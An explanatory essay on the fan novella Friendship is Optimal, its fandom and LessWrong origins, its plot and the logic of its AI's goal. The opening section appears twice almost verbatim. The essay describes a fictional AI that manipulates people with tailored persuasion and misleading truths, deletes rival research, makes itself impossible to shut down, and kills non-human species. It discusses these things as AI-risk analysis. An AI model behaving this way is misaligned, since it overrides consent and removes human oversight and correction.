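# Friendship is Optimal and the Optimalverse: a story about an AI that uploads humanity, and how its readers judge it

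## What is Friendship is Optimal and where did it come from?

*Friendship is Optimal* is a science fiction novella that a writer using the name Iceman published online in November 2012. It is fan fiction of *My Little Pony: Friendship is Magic*, an animated series for young girls that the toy company Hasbro launched in 2010. In the novella, Hasbro hires a games studio to make an official online game, Equestria Online, and the studio's chief executive, Hanna, builds an artificial intelligence to run it. The AI appears to players as Princess Celestia, who rules the ponies in the series, and her one goal is to satisfy people's values "through friendship and ponies". She persuades nearly all of humanity to give up their bodies and live inside the game. Then she takes apart the Earth, and a growing number of galaxies, for material to run the game on.

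Readers usually call the story's AI CelestAI, or Celest-A.I., to distinguish her from the cartoon princess. The name occurs only once in the story, according to the *Friendship is Optimal* entry on TV Tropes, a fan-written encyclopedia of storytelling devices. Readers can follow the novella without having watched the series. Iceman makes little use of the show's main cast, and CelestAI has little in common with the princess beyond her looks and her control of the sun.

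The novella came out of two online communities, the show's adult fans and LessWrong. The fans had their own large fiction site. LessWrong was a forum about human reasoning where many members expected a sufficiently capable AI to destroy humanity unless its makers took great care over its goals.

### The pony fandom

The series found an audience that Hasbro had not planned for. Tottori (2023), a university paper, traces the fandom to young men on the anonymous message board 4chan who first joked ironically about a children's cartoon and then became sincere fans. They called themselves bronies, from "bro" and "pony". Their first New York convention, in June 2011, drew about 100 people. The one in January 2012 drew 700, according to *Winter wrap-up at BroNYcon* (2012), a post on the community weblog MetaFilter, though its author joked that many of them seemed to be journalists.

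Iceman starts the story at this moment. The fictional Hasbro commissions the game to make money from these unexpected adult fans. According to TV Tropes, the story opens in mid-2011 and much of it takes place in 2012 and 2013, so the first readers saw their own fandom in a present and near future much like theirs. The main difference is that AI research in the story is about thirty years ahead of ours.

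Bronies also wrote a lot of fan fiction. Their main fiction site, FIMFiction, opened in July 2011, according to the encyclopedia article *My Little Pony: Friendship Is Magic fan fiction*. The Oxford Internet Institute's *'You've got to share. You've got to care'* (2015) reported that by March 2015 the site held over a billion words by more than thirty thousand authors, and described the fans as mostly men in their twenties. The encyclopedia article also cites a 2018 study in which 39% of bronies said they read fan fiction almost daily and 8.6% said they often wrote it. Those figures date from after the novella's release, but they give an idea of how many people on the site would read a long story by an unknown author.

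In the review essay *MLP: Immanetizing the Equestrian*, Gwern Branwen considers why this cartoon inspired so much writing. Part of the answer is that the show has a large cast and world, with many places and legends that the scripts mention but never explore. Hasbro also tolerated fan work more than most American companies do. Branwen thinks the show's optimism mattered too, and describes its setting as a utopia that people would want to live in. If that is right, it helps explain why Iceman could use ponies for a story about an AI that offers people paradise. Many readers had already half wished for this paradise, and the rest found it odd enough to view as somebody else's daydream.

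The site already had dark science fiction about ponies. *Fallout: Equestria*, a crossover with a post-apocalyptic video game, runs to about 2,000 pages. Even so, Branwen considers *Friendship is Optimal* perhaps the most unexpected pony story.

### What LessWrong believed about AI

LessWrong grew up around the essays of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, a small nonprofit that was renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Many of its early members came from transhumanist mailing lists, whose subscribers hoped that technology would let people escape ageing and death. From 2010, many newcomers came through Yudkowsky's fan novel, *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, so members already knew that fan fiction could bring new people to the forum's ideas. Some members were also pony fans. One of them, who was planning a story, asked the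 forum for arguments Princess Celestia could make against turning every pony immortal, and complained that all the arguments so far were too easy to refute.

The novella relies on five ideas that were common currency there.

A *superintelligence* is an AI far more capable than any human in practically every field. LessWrong writers expected one to arise through *recursive self-improvement*, in which an AI good enough at AI research improves its own design, becomes better at the research as a result, and repeats the process. They called a very rapid version of this "FOOM". *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects a long exchange about how fast it would be. Yudkowsky held that a single system could pull ahead of the whole world in a short time, while Robin Hanson, an economist, expected slower growth spread over many competitors. Iceman's plot follows Yudkowsky's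 version.

A *utility function* is a rule that scores outcomes, and an agent that has one acts to make the score as high as possible. LessWrong's stock example was Clippy, an imaginary AI whose score is the number of paperclips. Steven_Bukal, a LessWrong user who also commented on Iceman's draft, corrected a common mistake by pointing out that Clippy's score depends on how many paperclips exist, not on how many Clippy believes exist. An agent that scored its own beliefs could maximize its score by deceiving itself, but Clippy has to turn things into paperclips.

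*Wireheading* means producing reward or pleasure directly, instead of the things it normally tracks. The usual illustration was an AI told to maximise human pleasure that puts everyone on a dopamine drip. People on the forum tended to separate enjoying such a state from wanting it. Steven_Bukal, for example, reported probably liking it but neither wanting nor approving of it. CelestAI's goal refers to values, meaning what people care about, which may differ from what makes them feel good.

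*Uploading* means copying a person's mind into a computer. In the novella the process destroys the body, and the characters call it emigrating to Equestria. Uploading was a familiar hope on a forum with transhumanist roots, but it was probably new to most pony fans.

In *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky listed his expectations for AI. In the default case, he wrote, researchers with only shallow insight build the first self-improving AI. It changes itself haphazardly, and its values may drift. Eventually it becomes smart enough to guarantee that further changes preserve its values, which then stay fixed forever. In the case he hoped for, the builders understand their work so well that the AI can modify itself a billion times without changing its values. He called this a Friendly AI. He added that people who know what they are doing would not write an AI that values a collection of things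 its programmers happen to favour.

"Friendship and ponies" is such a bag, which makes the novella more interesting than a plain disaster story. Unlike the shallow researchers, Hanna knows the danger, and one of her main reasons for building CelestAI is her fear that someone careless will build a worse AI first. TV Tropes calls her safeguards only mostly right. Iceman was writing about a near miss, an AI whose goal includes much of what people want, plus some things that nobody would have chosen to make permanent.

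LessWrong's view of AI had critics within the field. In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, an essay excerpted on the forum, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel agreed that advanced AI could threaten human survival, but disputed the much stronger claim that it almost certainly would unless its builders had first proved their design safe. After at least skimming everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject, Goertzel had found no clear logical argument for that claim and had to piece one together. I think a novella can answer only part of this complaint. It can show readers how one step of the argument would lead to the next, but it can't make any of the steps more probable.

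## What is Friendship is Optimal and where did it come from?

*Friendship is Optimal* is a science fiction novella that a writer using the name Iceman published online in November 2012. It is fan fiction of *My Little Pony: Friendship is Magic*, an animated series for young girls that the toy company Hasbro launched in 2010. In the novella, Hasbro hires a games studio to make an official online game, Equestria Online, and the studio's chief executive, Hanna, builds an artificial intelligence to run it. The AI appears to players as Princess Celestia, who rules the ponies in the series, and her only goal is to satisfy people's values "through friendship and ponies". She persuades nearly all of humanity to give up their bodies and live inside the game. She then takes apart the Earth and a growing number of galaxies for material to run the game on.

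Readers usually call her CelestAI, or Celest-A.I., to distinguish her from the cartoon princess. The name occurs only once in the story, according to TV Tropes' *Friendship is Optimal*, an entry in a fan-written encyclopedia of storytelling devices. Readers can follow the novella without having watched the series. Iceman makes little use of the show's main cast, and CelestAI doesn't share much with the princess beyond her looks and her control of the sun.

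The novella came out of two online communities. One was the show's adult fans, who had their own large fiction site. The other was LessWrong, a forum about human reasoning where many members expected a sufficiently capable AI to destroy humanity unless its makers were very careful about its goals.

### The pony fandom

The series found an audience that Hasbro had not planned for. Tottori (2023), a university paper on the fandom, traces it to young men on the anonymous message board 4chan who began by making ironic jokes about the children's cartoon and became sincere fans. They called themselves bronies, from "bro" and "pony". Their first New York convention, in June 2011, drew about 100 people. *Winter wrap-up at BroNYcon* (2012), a post on the community weblog MetaFilter, puts attendance at the January 2012 convention at 700, though the poster joked that many of them seemed to be journalists.

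Iceman starts the story at this moment. The fictional Hasbro commissions the game to make money from these unexpected adult fans. TV Tropes puts the opening in mid-2011 and much of the action in 2012 and 2013, so the first readers were reading about their own fandom in a present and near future much like theirs. The big difference is that AI research in the story is about thirty years ahead of ours.

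Bronies also wrote a lot of fiction. Their main fiction site, FIMFiction, opened in July 2011, according to the encyclopedia article *My Little Pony: Friendship Is Magic fan fiction*. The Oxford Internet Institute's *'You've got to share. You've got to care'* (2015) reported that by March 2015 the site held over a billion words by more than thirty thousand authors, and described the fans as mostly men in their twenties. In a 2018 study cited in the encyclopedia article, 39% of bronies said they read fan fiction almost daily and 8.6% said they often wrote it. These figures are from after the novella's release, but they give an idea of how many people in the fandom would take on a long story by an unknown author.

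Gwern Branwen's review essay *MLP: Immanetizing the Equestrian* discusses why this cartoon produced so much fan work. One reason is the show's large cast and world, which leave fans plenty to fill in. Another is that Hasbro tolerated fan work more than most American companies do. Branwen thinks the show's optimism mattered too, and describes its setting as a utopia that people would actually want to live in. If that is right, it helps explain why ponies suited a story about an AI that offers people paradise. Many readers had already half wished for this paradise, and the rest could look at it as something other people wanted.

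Dark science fiction with ponies was not rare in the fandom. One example is *Fallout: Equestria*, a crossover of about 2,000 pages with a post-apocalyptic video game. But Branwen considers *Friendship is Optimal* perhaps the most unexpected pony story.

### What LessWrong believed about AI

LessWrong formed around the essays of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, a small nonprofit renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Many early members came from transhumanist mailing lists, whose subscribers hoped that technology would let people escape ageing and death. From 2010, many newcomers found the site through Yudkowsky's fan novel *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, so members had already seen fan fiction draw people to their ideas. Some members were also fans of *My Little Pony*. One of them, who was planning a story, asked the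 others for arguments Princess Celestia could use against making every pony immortal, and complained that the arguments so far were too easy to refute.

The novella relies on five ideas that were common currency there.

A *superintelligence* is an AI far more capable than any human in practically every field. LessWrong writers expected one to arise through *recursive self-improvement*, in which an AI good enough at AI research improves its own design, becomes better at the research as a result, and repeats the cycle. They called the explosive version of this "FOOM". *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects a long exchange on how explosive it would be. Yudkowsky held that a single system could quickly pull ahead of the whole world, while Robin Hanson, an economist, expected slower growth spread over many competitors. Iceman's plot follows Yudkowsky's version.

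A *utility function* is a rule that scores outcomes, and an agent that has one acts to make the score as high as possible. LessWrong's stock example was Clippy, an imaginary AI whose score is the number of paperclips. Steven_Bukal, a LessWrong user who also commented on Iceman's draft, clarified a point people often get wrong, which is that Clippy's score depends on how many paperclips actually exist, not on how many Clippy believes exist. Clippy therefore has to turn things into paperclips, while an agent that scored its own beliefs could maximize its score by deceiving itself.

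*Wireheading* means producing reward or pleasure directly, in place of the things they normally track. The usual example was an AI told to maximise human pleasure that puts everyone on a dopamine drip. A person can enjoy such a state without wanting it. Steven_Bukal reported probably liking it, but not wanting or approving of it. CelestAI's goal refers to values, meaning what people care about, which may differ from what makes them feel good.

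*Uploading* means copying a person's mind into a computer. In the novella, the process destroys the body, and the characters call it emigrating to Equestria. Uploading was a familiar hope on a forum with transhumanist roots, but the idea was probably new to most pony fans.

In *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky listed his expectations for AI. By default, he wrote, researchers with only shallow insight build the first self-improving AI. It changes itself haphazardly, and its values may drift until it is smart enough to guarantee the results of further changes. The values it has at that point stay fixed forever. He hoped instead for a Friendly AI, whose builders understand their work so well that it can modify itself a billion times in a row and keep the same values. He added that the good guys would not write an AI that values a bag of things its programmers happen to favour.

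"Friendship and ponies" is such a bag. But Hanna, unlike the shallow researchers, knows the danger. One of her main reasons for building CelestAI is her fear that a badly programmed AI will otherwise destroy humanity. TV Tropes describes her safeguards as only mostly right. Iceman was writing about an AI whose goal is nearly right, in that it includes much of what people want, plus some things that few would have chosen to make permanent.

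This picture of AI had critics inside the field. In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, an essay that a user excerpted on LessWrong, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel agreed that advanced AI could threaten human survival. He objected to the much stronger view that it almost certainly would unless its builders had first proved their design safe. After at least skimming everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject, he had found no clear logical argument for that view and had to piece one together. A novella can answer part of this complaint by showing how each step would lead to the next, but it can't make any of the steps more probable.

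Iceman's comments from years later, which LessWrong collects under *All of iceman's Comments + Replies*, show how Iceman understood the doctrine. Iceman, a long-time donor to MIRI who had turned against much of its thinking by 2023, recalled the institute predicting that AI would come only from systems with utility functions that recursively bootstrap themselves, and that the takeoff would be fast. Other users disputed this. One asked for a link to any such prediction, and another pointed out that MIRI had also run a research programme on machine learning. These objections concern MIRI's history more than the novella, since CelestAI is the kind of machine Iceman described.

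LessWrong writers also worried about how few people were listening. *AI Risk and Opportunity*, a strategy series on the forum, lists open questions from Luke Muehlhauser. Some are about policy, such as how to reduce the risk of an AI arms race. Others are about persuasion, including how to attract more funding and support, and how much it would help to raise the "sanity waterline", the general level of clear thinking. Iceman had a similar motive and wrote the story partly to draw attention to AI research and safety, according to TV Tropes.

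### Draft and release

Iceman shared the draft with LessWrong as an online document, and readers there helped edit it. On 13 November 2012 Iceman submitted the story to FIMFiction, whose moderators had to approve it, and took down the link to the draft. The story went up the next day, and Iceman released it in instalments.

Steven_Bukal, who came late to the discussion and liked the story a great deal, first suggested trying the draft on bronies from outside LessWrong to find ideas that needed more explanation. In particular, by chapter 5 these readers might start wondering why nobody, including Hanna's money-minded colleague Lars, ever tries to shut Celestia down, and they might still be wondering at the end. Steven_Bukal's answer was that by the time people notice a superintelligence doing something they want to stop, it is probably far too late, and that Celestia would have made herself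 invincible to human technology before doing anything to antagonise people. This reasoning was standard on LessWrong, but newcomers couldn't be expected to supply it themselves.

In another comment, Steven_Bukal liked how often the draft showed that anyone who talks with a superintelligence, even casually, will probably end up in the state of mind it wants. Like some earlier commenters, Steven_Bukal wanted Iceman to go further and have CelestAI tailor her approach to each person, perhaps even by giving different people contradictory information. It isn't clear how far Iceman took this advice. According to TV Tropes, CelestAI rarely lies outright in the published story, since people might stop trusting her, and instead relies on omissions and statements that are only literally true.

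The last request was for more closure on the largest scale. An AI that turns matter into computers will eventually run out of matter, and Steven_Bukal wanted to know what she planned to do then, such as slowing her servers down over time or hoping for a breakthrough in physics. The published version ends after hundreds of millions of years, with the AI still harvesting galaxies.

Iceman described the story differently to its two audiences. The launch announcement on LessWrong called it "a story about an optimizer" written to "satisfy human values through friendship and ponies". On that forum, an optimizer is any system that searches for the actions that maximize its score, so LessWrong readers would have known from the word to expect trouble. The blurb reprinted by the book site Shortform has no such warning. It introduces Hanna, her contract and her AI, and says that Princess Celestia will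 satisfy everybody's values and that "it will be completely consensual". The difference between "human values" in the announcement and "everybody's values" in the blurb matters because much of the plot depends on who counts as human.

The novella is short enough to read in an evening. Its prologue and chapters follow a handful of characters from the planning of the game into the far future. It also alludes to *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*, an older web novel about a computer that gains control over the laws of physics. Hanna daydreams that Celestia might discover some basic physical law and become all-powerful at once, then scolds herself for magical thinking. Celestia instead has to gain power mostly by talking to people and thinking faster than they do, although TV Tropes points out that she gets some help from unrealistic nanobots.

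Friendship is Optimal is the only story Iceman has written in the setting. Iceman gave other writers permission to use it and set up a FIMFiction group for their work, and readers have recorded audio versions for YouTube. The novella has not been sold through ordinary booksellers because Hasbro owns the ponies. Replying to Iceman on LessWrong, one user suggested removing enough of the My Little Pony material to sell the story on Amazon, and said someone else could do the work.

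## What happens in the story?

Before the pony game, Hanna's company, Hofvarpnir Studios, had made one game. The studio is named after a magical horse in Norse mythology. A contributor to TV Tropes' *YMMV / Friendship is Optimal*, a companion page for readers' reactions, noticed that the name combines the themes of the only two games the studio ever makes, one Norse and one about horses.

The Norse game was *The Fall of Asgard*. Hanna, one of the world's leading experts on AI, built an AI for it called Loki. When Loki began to show signs of wanting to take over the world, the studio successfully shut it down. Hasbro comes to Hanna with an offer after this. According to TV Tropes, AI in the story is ahead of the real world's because researchers there first created advanced systems in the early 2000s.

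The Hasbro executive who pitches the pony game has a low opinion of people and uses it as a selling point. He argues that players are used to games in which they fight and kill everything in sight, so a game about something else would be new to them. (Some players of the finished game fight anyway, and CelestAI lets them because fighting satisfies their values.) Hofvarpnir wins the contract largely because it is good at procedural generation, in which software creates a game's places and events as they are needed, so designers don't have to build each one by hand. It also helps that Hanna loved *My Little Pony* as a child.

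Iceman leaves open how much Hanna foresees. TV Tropes lists her among characters who do harm without realising it, but also mentions hints that she mostly knows what will happen and chooses it as the best outcome she can get before someone else's AI wins. It also criticises her for being so sure the work is urgent that she never notices she is rich enough to build whatever AI she thinks the world needs, without involving a toy company or putting ponies in the AI's goal.

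### Equestria Online

The prologue introduces two friends, David and James, who are curious about the new game. James expects it to be bad because Hofvarpnir has had little time to make it and games based on films and television shows usually disappoint. One of the characters compares the new game with *World of Warcraft*, the best-known online role-playing game of the period. The comparison includes that game's chores, such as killing animals to collect twenty of some body part.

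The game turns out to be far better than James feared. A new player begins as a pony version of themselves, which copies the player's gestures and speech. The other ponies answer whatever the player says instead of choosing from a fixed list of lines, and a few of them warn newcomers not to mention the human world to the rest. CelestAI controls all of these characters, though many players don't know this at first. When she wants feedback on the game, she talks to players directly as herself.

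David's first real encounter is with Butterscotch, a very shy unicorn who is being bullied by another pony. He suggests that she block the bully, as a person would on any website, instead of putting up with it or fighting back. He also agrees to be her friend, the first she has had, and the game raises his kindness score by two points. CelestAI hasn't given him a pony name yet, so he is still called "Unnamed Unicorn #14". The friendship becomes a romance while David is still a human playing a computer game.

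Equestria Online also has badges for nearly everything, high-score boards, and a currency called "bits". They are useful only for showing off, but players like to see their numbers go up, and CelestAI uses the numbers to steer what players do. She still does this later, when the players live inside the game.

### Emigrating to Equestria

CelestAI then invents uploading. When people play at a screen, she sees only part of what they care about, and they log off at the end of the evening. Once she has uploaded someone, she knows their mind completely and can work towards the highest satisfaction that person could reach. From then on she wants everyone to emigrate.

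Hanna's restrictions require the AI to get a person's spoken or written agreement before uploading them. The AI also needs a business deal to offer uploading to the public, and she negotiates it herself. Hanna's colleague Lars thinks very little of the deal, but he goes along with it because he and the others stand to make a lot of money from Hasbro's game, and because he can tell people the whole thing was his idea.

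The business serves the public through a chain of Equestria Experience centres. Customers can visit the simulated world there, meet CelestAI, drink a virtual beer and go home, or they can stay for good. Many of the first to stay are terminally ill, and emigration gives them healthy bodies that never age. Others are escaping from people. Rachel, a young girl whose mother abuses her, runs away to one of the centres and becomes Almond Tart, a pegasus filly.

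David is lonely and has had no luck with dating, and CelestAI plays on this until he agrees to upload, though he has no illness or abuser to escape. He wakes as Light Sparks, a unicorn. CelestAI has altered his mind, as she does everyone's, so that he moves on four legs as if he had done it for years, knows the right gestures for polite company, and finds ponies attractive. She has not given him any skill at magic, so he has to learn to use his horn from the beginning. TV Tropes suggests that this is almost certainly because he likes learning things that way.

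Butterscotch is waiting for David. She had been a character operated by CelestAI, but when David emigrates, CelestAI gives her a mind of her own. CelestAI also edits her past, keeping most of her history with David but removing the constant bullying. They flirt nervously and go back to his room. In the next scene they are cuddling, and the game gives them an achievement for it.

His new life resembles a pleasant puzzle. His apartment is high above the ground, yet he reaches it from the street by climbing a short flight of stairs and walking down a level hallway. The solution to one of his magic problems is based on the Konami Code, a sequence of button presses that unlocked advantages in 1980s video games, the kind of joke David would have enjoyed at home. He notices that an intellectual breakthrough earned him four times as many bits as a particularly good bout of sex, and wonders whether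 it really made him four times as happy.

James, who once argued with him about whether the game would be any good, follows him into Equestria, where James becomes Dark Roast and runs a coffee shop. Each uploaded person lives in a shard, a part of Equestria built around one person or a few. The two friends live in different shards, and the shop is connected to Light Sparks's shard only some of the time.

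### The world they left

Iceman shows how these departures affect the people who stay mostly through what stops working. The people who keep a society running often do necessary jobs they don't enjoy, so they have good reason to leave. As they go, life gets worse for everyone who stays, which gives more people a reason to follow. TV Tropes describes the outside world as becoming thoroughly miserable, and places human extinction a few decades after the mass emigration.

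Some people resist violently, but this doesn't slow the AI down. Terrorists in Afghanistan try to attack the centres with suicide bombs and fail. An enraged restaurant owner uses a frying pan to smash a centre's statue of Pinkie Pie, one of the main ponies in the television series, and then threatens Lars with the pan.

Only other programmers might have been able to stop CelestAI, and she acts against them early. After she discovers that other researchers are trying to build AIs, she breaks into every website she can find that holds a copy of Hanna's research and deletes it. She also persuades as many people who understand the work as she can to emigrate, so that their knowledge leaves Earth with them. By then a few rival AIs exist, including one on course to fix every human face in something like a smile, and she destroys them too.

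Lars is slower to emigrate than David. He has profited more from Equestria than almost anybody, but he despises it and thinks the ponies are girly. TV Tropes reads him as the story's ordinary man, interested in money and the status it brings. The emigration business that made him rich is also removing the people who would sell him things or be impressed by him. He asks "What good is having all this money" if he can't spend it on making himself happy.

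CelestAI forces him to come to a centre to talk to her, where she calls him Hoppy Times, the pony name she chose for him. He gets so angry that smoke literally comes out of his ears, which is possible in a simulated world. He eventually agrees to emigrate, partly because he has been drinking. His first month as a pony is wretched, so he asks CelestAI to change his mind to make him enjoy it, and she does. Hoppy Times then spends most of his time getting drunk and having sex, in a shard with nearly a hundred mares for every stallion. By the end of the story he no longer minds that he has no money and nobody to envy him for it.

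Hanna emigrates too, and becomes an alicorn, a pony with both wings and a horn. Other people don't get this form. Most new arrivals become unicorns, pegasi or earth ponies, which have neither wings nor a horn. Hanna takes the part of Princess Luna, Princess Celestia's sister in the television series. Iceman strongly implies that she and CelestAI become lovers, which the text describes as CelestAI satisfying her values. Luna is surprised by how many other uploaded humans CelestAI also sleeps with, but then reminds herself that she can hardly complain.

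### The last man on Earth

Nearly everyone has uploaded by now. CelestAI never stops asking those who still refuse, and any agreement counts, even one blurted out in anger. A contributor to TV Tropes concludes that a holdout can only give in, commit suicide, or put up with the invitations for life and never once agree.

One man, the last human left on Earth, dies without agreeing to upload. TV Tropes calls persuading him about the only thing CelestAI turns out to be unable to do. The failure doesn't trouble her much, since nobody is left outside to persuade, and she moves on to her next task.

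Shortly after his death she begins to take the Earth apart. She uses what writers on nanotechnology call "grey goo", swarms of tiny machines that convert whatever they touch, in this case into computing hardware for Equestria. Every animal and plant still alive on the planet dies. Iceman says little about what the final years were like for people who stayed. One of the things that disturbed a TV Tropes contributor afterwards was what it must have been like to watch civilisation slowly collapse.

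### Inside and outside

Nothing comparable disturbs the uploaded characters. Iceman moves the story forward in longer and longer jumps, and after each one the ponies are still doing well. A pony who dies in an accident wakes up in a hospital, a little sore. Pregnancy takes three months, doesn't hurt, and happens only to those who want it. CelestAI has removed tedious bodily functions but kept eating and sex, because most people like them. Ponies are vegetarian, but anyone who misses meat can eat plants that taste like it. She has also kept a copy of all human art, so the ponies can still enjoy films and books about a world that no longer exists.

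CelestAI can also make a pony more intelligent or improve its memory if that would satisfy its values, and some ponies ask her to. She can remove boredom in the same way, which helps explain why very few people tire of living. She lets some of those few die if they ask and she is convinced that death would satisfy them.

After converting the Earth into computing hardware, she converts the rest of the solar system and then the Milky Way. She can't travel faster than light, so her probes take a very long time to reach the nearest stars and far longer to reach other galaxies. She doesn't mind waiting, because she can't die and already has more than enough computing power to keep everyone in Equestria happy. She sends copies of herself ahead to start harvesting when they arrive. In one distant galaxy she finds a six-limbed species that fits her definition of "human", and persuades its members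 to upload. Other intelligent species don't fit the definition, so she turns them into hardware.

By the closing scenes, Equestria is too large for an unmodified mind to understand. CelestAI has so much computing power that time in all the shards passes many times faster than it does outside. She plans to continue until she has harvested all the matter in the universe.

Unlike the reader, the ponies very probably don't know all this. According to TV Tropes, it's likely that nobody in Equestria will ever find out, or could do anything if they did. Hanna, who has become Princess Luna, would have the most reason to ask. But by the end, according to TV Tropes, one of the things she values most is not having made a terrible mistake, and CelestAI easily satisfies that value along with her others.

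## Why does the AI's goal save humans and destroy everyone else?

Throughout the story, CelestAI pursues the goal that her maker, Hanna, gave her, and she never turns against Hanna. The same goal leads her to offer a dying patient a healthy body and to take apart inhabited planets, because of the details of what Hanna told her to maximise.

### The parts of the goal

Because CelestAI's goal is to satisfy values rather than maximise happiness, she lets Light Sparks struggle with his horn and lets a few ponies die when they ask to. An AI that maximised happiness could have given him the skill and the pride of mastering it at the same moment, and would have cheered up every pony who asked to die. TV Tropes adds that ponies can still suffer mentally, though CelestAI does her best to lessen it.

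CelestAI satisfies bad values as readily as good ones because she cannot judge anyone morally. A blogger at Eldraeverse, a science fiction setting with its own godlike AI, counted this among the story's really horrifying implications in a 2016 post. The blogger objects that CelestAI creates thinking beings to satisfy other people's values without first checking whether those values are sane or ethical.

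The words "through friendship and ponies" restrict CelestAI's methods. As a running joke, Iceman has her constantly amend what she has just said to include them. The restriction also rules out many good lives. Someone who would most like to be a human fisherman on a real sea instead gets the best life available to a pony. CelestAI still has some flexibility, and her Equestria departs from the television series in places, partly because this lets her make fewer changes to a newcomer's mind.

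In the plot, only "human values" count, as in Iceman's launch announcement, rather than "everybody's values", as in the blurb. Hanna had to define "human" with a test that a machine could apply. TV Tropes infers that an organism passes if its brain is structured like ours. Body shape evidently doesn't matter, because the six-limbed species passes, and CelestAI remarks that most people wouldn't consider it human. Earth's other animals all fail. Presumably that includes chimpanzees, whose brains are very like ours, so the test must depend on something more specific than general brain anatomy.

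Generated ponies, the conscious inhabitants CelestAI creates to suit an uploaded person, also count. Iceman has said outside the story that CelestAI values them and humans equally.

### The goal as a formula

The goal can be written as a short formula, reconstructed here from how CelestAI behaves. She chooses the plan *p* that makes this total as large as possible:

*U*(*p*) = Σ *s*ᵢ(*p*), summed over every mind *i* that meets the definition of a human

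In the formula, *s*ᵢ(*p*) stands for how far the plan satisfies the values of mind *i* through friendship and ponies, added up over the whole of that mind's life. The total is subject to the consent rule, which forbids CelestAI to upload or alter a human mind without that person's stated agreement. (She finds many ways round the rule, but it does shape her plans.)

A mind that doesn't meet the definition isn't counted in the sum, so neither its pleasures nor its death changes the total.

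Suppose, using numbers invented for this example, that CelestAI finds two planets with a billion inhabitants each. Life is equally good on both, but nobody on planet A meets the definition and everybody on planet B does. An inhabitant who meets the definition scores 1 point living as they do now and 50 points in Equestria. CelestAI already has plenty of computing power, so another planet's worth of hardware adds only 0.001 points, after subtracting the resources the probe uses.

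| What CelestAI does | Points from planet A | Points from planet B |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the planet alone | 0 | 1 billion |
| Turns it into hardware, inhabitants included | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Uploads the inhabitants, then turns it into hardware | Less than 0.001, because running their minds uses hardware and scores nothing | Just over 50 billion |

So she uploads the people of planet B and kills the people of planet A. She doesn't need to dislike the people of planet A to do this. Their planet only has to be worth a thousandth of a point to her, because the alternative is worth exactly zero.

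It matters that the zero is exact. If Hanna had given every other mind a trillionth of the weight of a human one, the inhabitants of planet A would be worth 0.001 points where they are and 0.05 points in Equestria, so CelestAI would do better by keeping them alive. A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?*, a LessWrong post about real AI, makes a similar argument about humanity, estimating that a moderately advanced civilisation could use much less than a trillionth of its resources and have almost no chance of serious trouble from us. On this view, sparing a weak species takes so little that even a tiny preference for or against its survival would matter more than the resources gained by destroying it. The important question about any powerful AI is then whether it cares about us even a tiny amount. CelestAI doesn't care about non-humans at all, because Hanna wrote a test that a mind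 either passes or fails, and gave no weight to minds that fail.

### The aliens, the animals and the last man

In the story, CelestAI finds both kinds of planet. The six-limbed species lives on a planet like B, and the intelligent species she turns into hardware live on planets like A. Iceman says little about their destruction, and a TV Tropes contributor lists what they had to endure among the story's most frightening unanswered questions.

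CelestAI seems able to predict the consequences of turning everything else into hardware, but they don't affect her score. TV Tropes describes her instead as evil without knowing it, saying that her programming doesn't allow her to consider those consequences. That seems slightly wrong, because the same page credits her with understanding human morality, and she has to know a good deal about a species to decide that it isn't human.

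The same rule protects the last man on Earth. CelestAI starts converting the planet only after he dies, so until then the forests and whales survive because he does. The formula can explain why she waits. He counts as a human, he might still agree to upload, and an uploaded life that lasts for millions of years is worth far more to her than getting the Earth's matter a few decades sooner. But the formula wouldn't protect him if killing him scored higher. The consent rule covers uploading and altering people, not killing them, so either Hanna added another rule or he was safe only because the calculation happened to favor keeping him alive.

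CelestAI doesn't care about other species herself, but many of the people in her sum care about whales, and would care about aliens if they knew of any. Their concern ought to give her some reason to spare other species, yet it doesn't seem to. The most likely explanation is that her score depends on how things seem to the person. If it depended on how things really are, as Clippy's does, she would lose points for every nature lover in Equestria as the real forests disappeared. But the ponies very probably never find out, and she seems to lose no points. Similarly, CelestAI easily satisfies Hanna's wish not to have made a terrible mistake, even though whether Hanna made one depends on facts about the universe.

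Alternatively, the lost forests may count against her but be outweighed by the gain from extra hardware. This reading also fits the plot, but less well, because many people care about nature and CelestAI has little immediate need for the hardware.

### The AI that would have made everyone smile

CelestAI's goal looks much better when compared with that of a rival AI, which a depressed programmer created by accident. The rival was about to use a synthetic plague to freeze every human face in a smile when CelestAI destroyed it.

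Iceman seems to have taken the idea from Yudkowsky. In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky criticises a proposal to train an AI to recognise happiness from people's faces, voices and gestures, and then make happiness its goal. He argues that such an AI might fill the universe with tiny molecular pictures of smiling faces, because they would match what it had learned to look for and it could make far more of them than happy people.

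To explain how this could happen, he tells a story, which he admits may not be true, about a neural network that researchers trained to spot camouflaged tanks. It did very well on their photographs, but they had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, and the network had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones. Success on one set of cases gives no statistical guarantee of success on a set that differs even slightly. Smiles and happiness go together in ordinary life, much as tanks and clouds did in the photographs, but a powerful enough AI could produce smiles without making people happy.

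Hanna's definition of a human fails in a similar way, although she wrote it herself rather than training a network to learn it. On Earth, leaving animals aside, "human" and "a person whose life matters" refer to the same beings. She could have checked the definition against everyone alive and found no mistakes. It fails only when the AI reaches other solar systems, where there are people who aren't human, and by then nobody can correct it.

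### Is value as fragile as Yudkowsky thought?

Yudkowsky made the more general argument in his 2009 essay *Value is Fragile*. He wrote that no short principle generates all human values, and that losing just one of them could ruin the future. His best-known example is boredom. An AI that shared all our values except our wish for new experiences might find the single best experience and repeat it until the end of time. He claimed that several possible omissions would be this bad, though not that all would. He concluded that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals shaping it reliably inherit human values in detail.

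The smile AI fits this argument well, but CelestAI fits it only in part. Her goal contains "ponies", which is not a fundamental human value, yet Equestria has friendship, discovery, art and coffee shops. This is because Hanna told CelestAI to find out what each person values and satisfy that, so the complexity comes from the people and Hanna didn't have to write it down. Most ponies can even still get bored, because CelestAI removes boredom only from those who ask.

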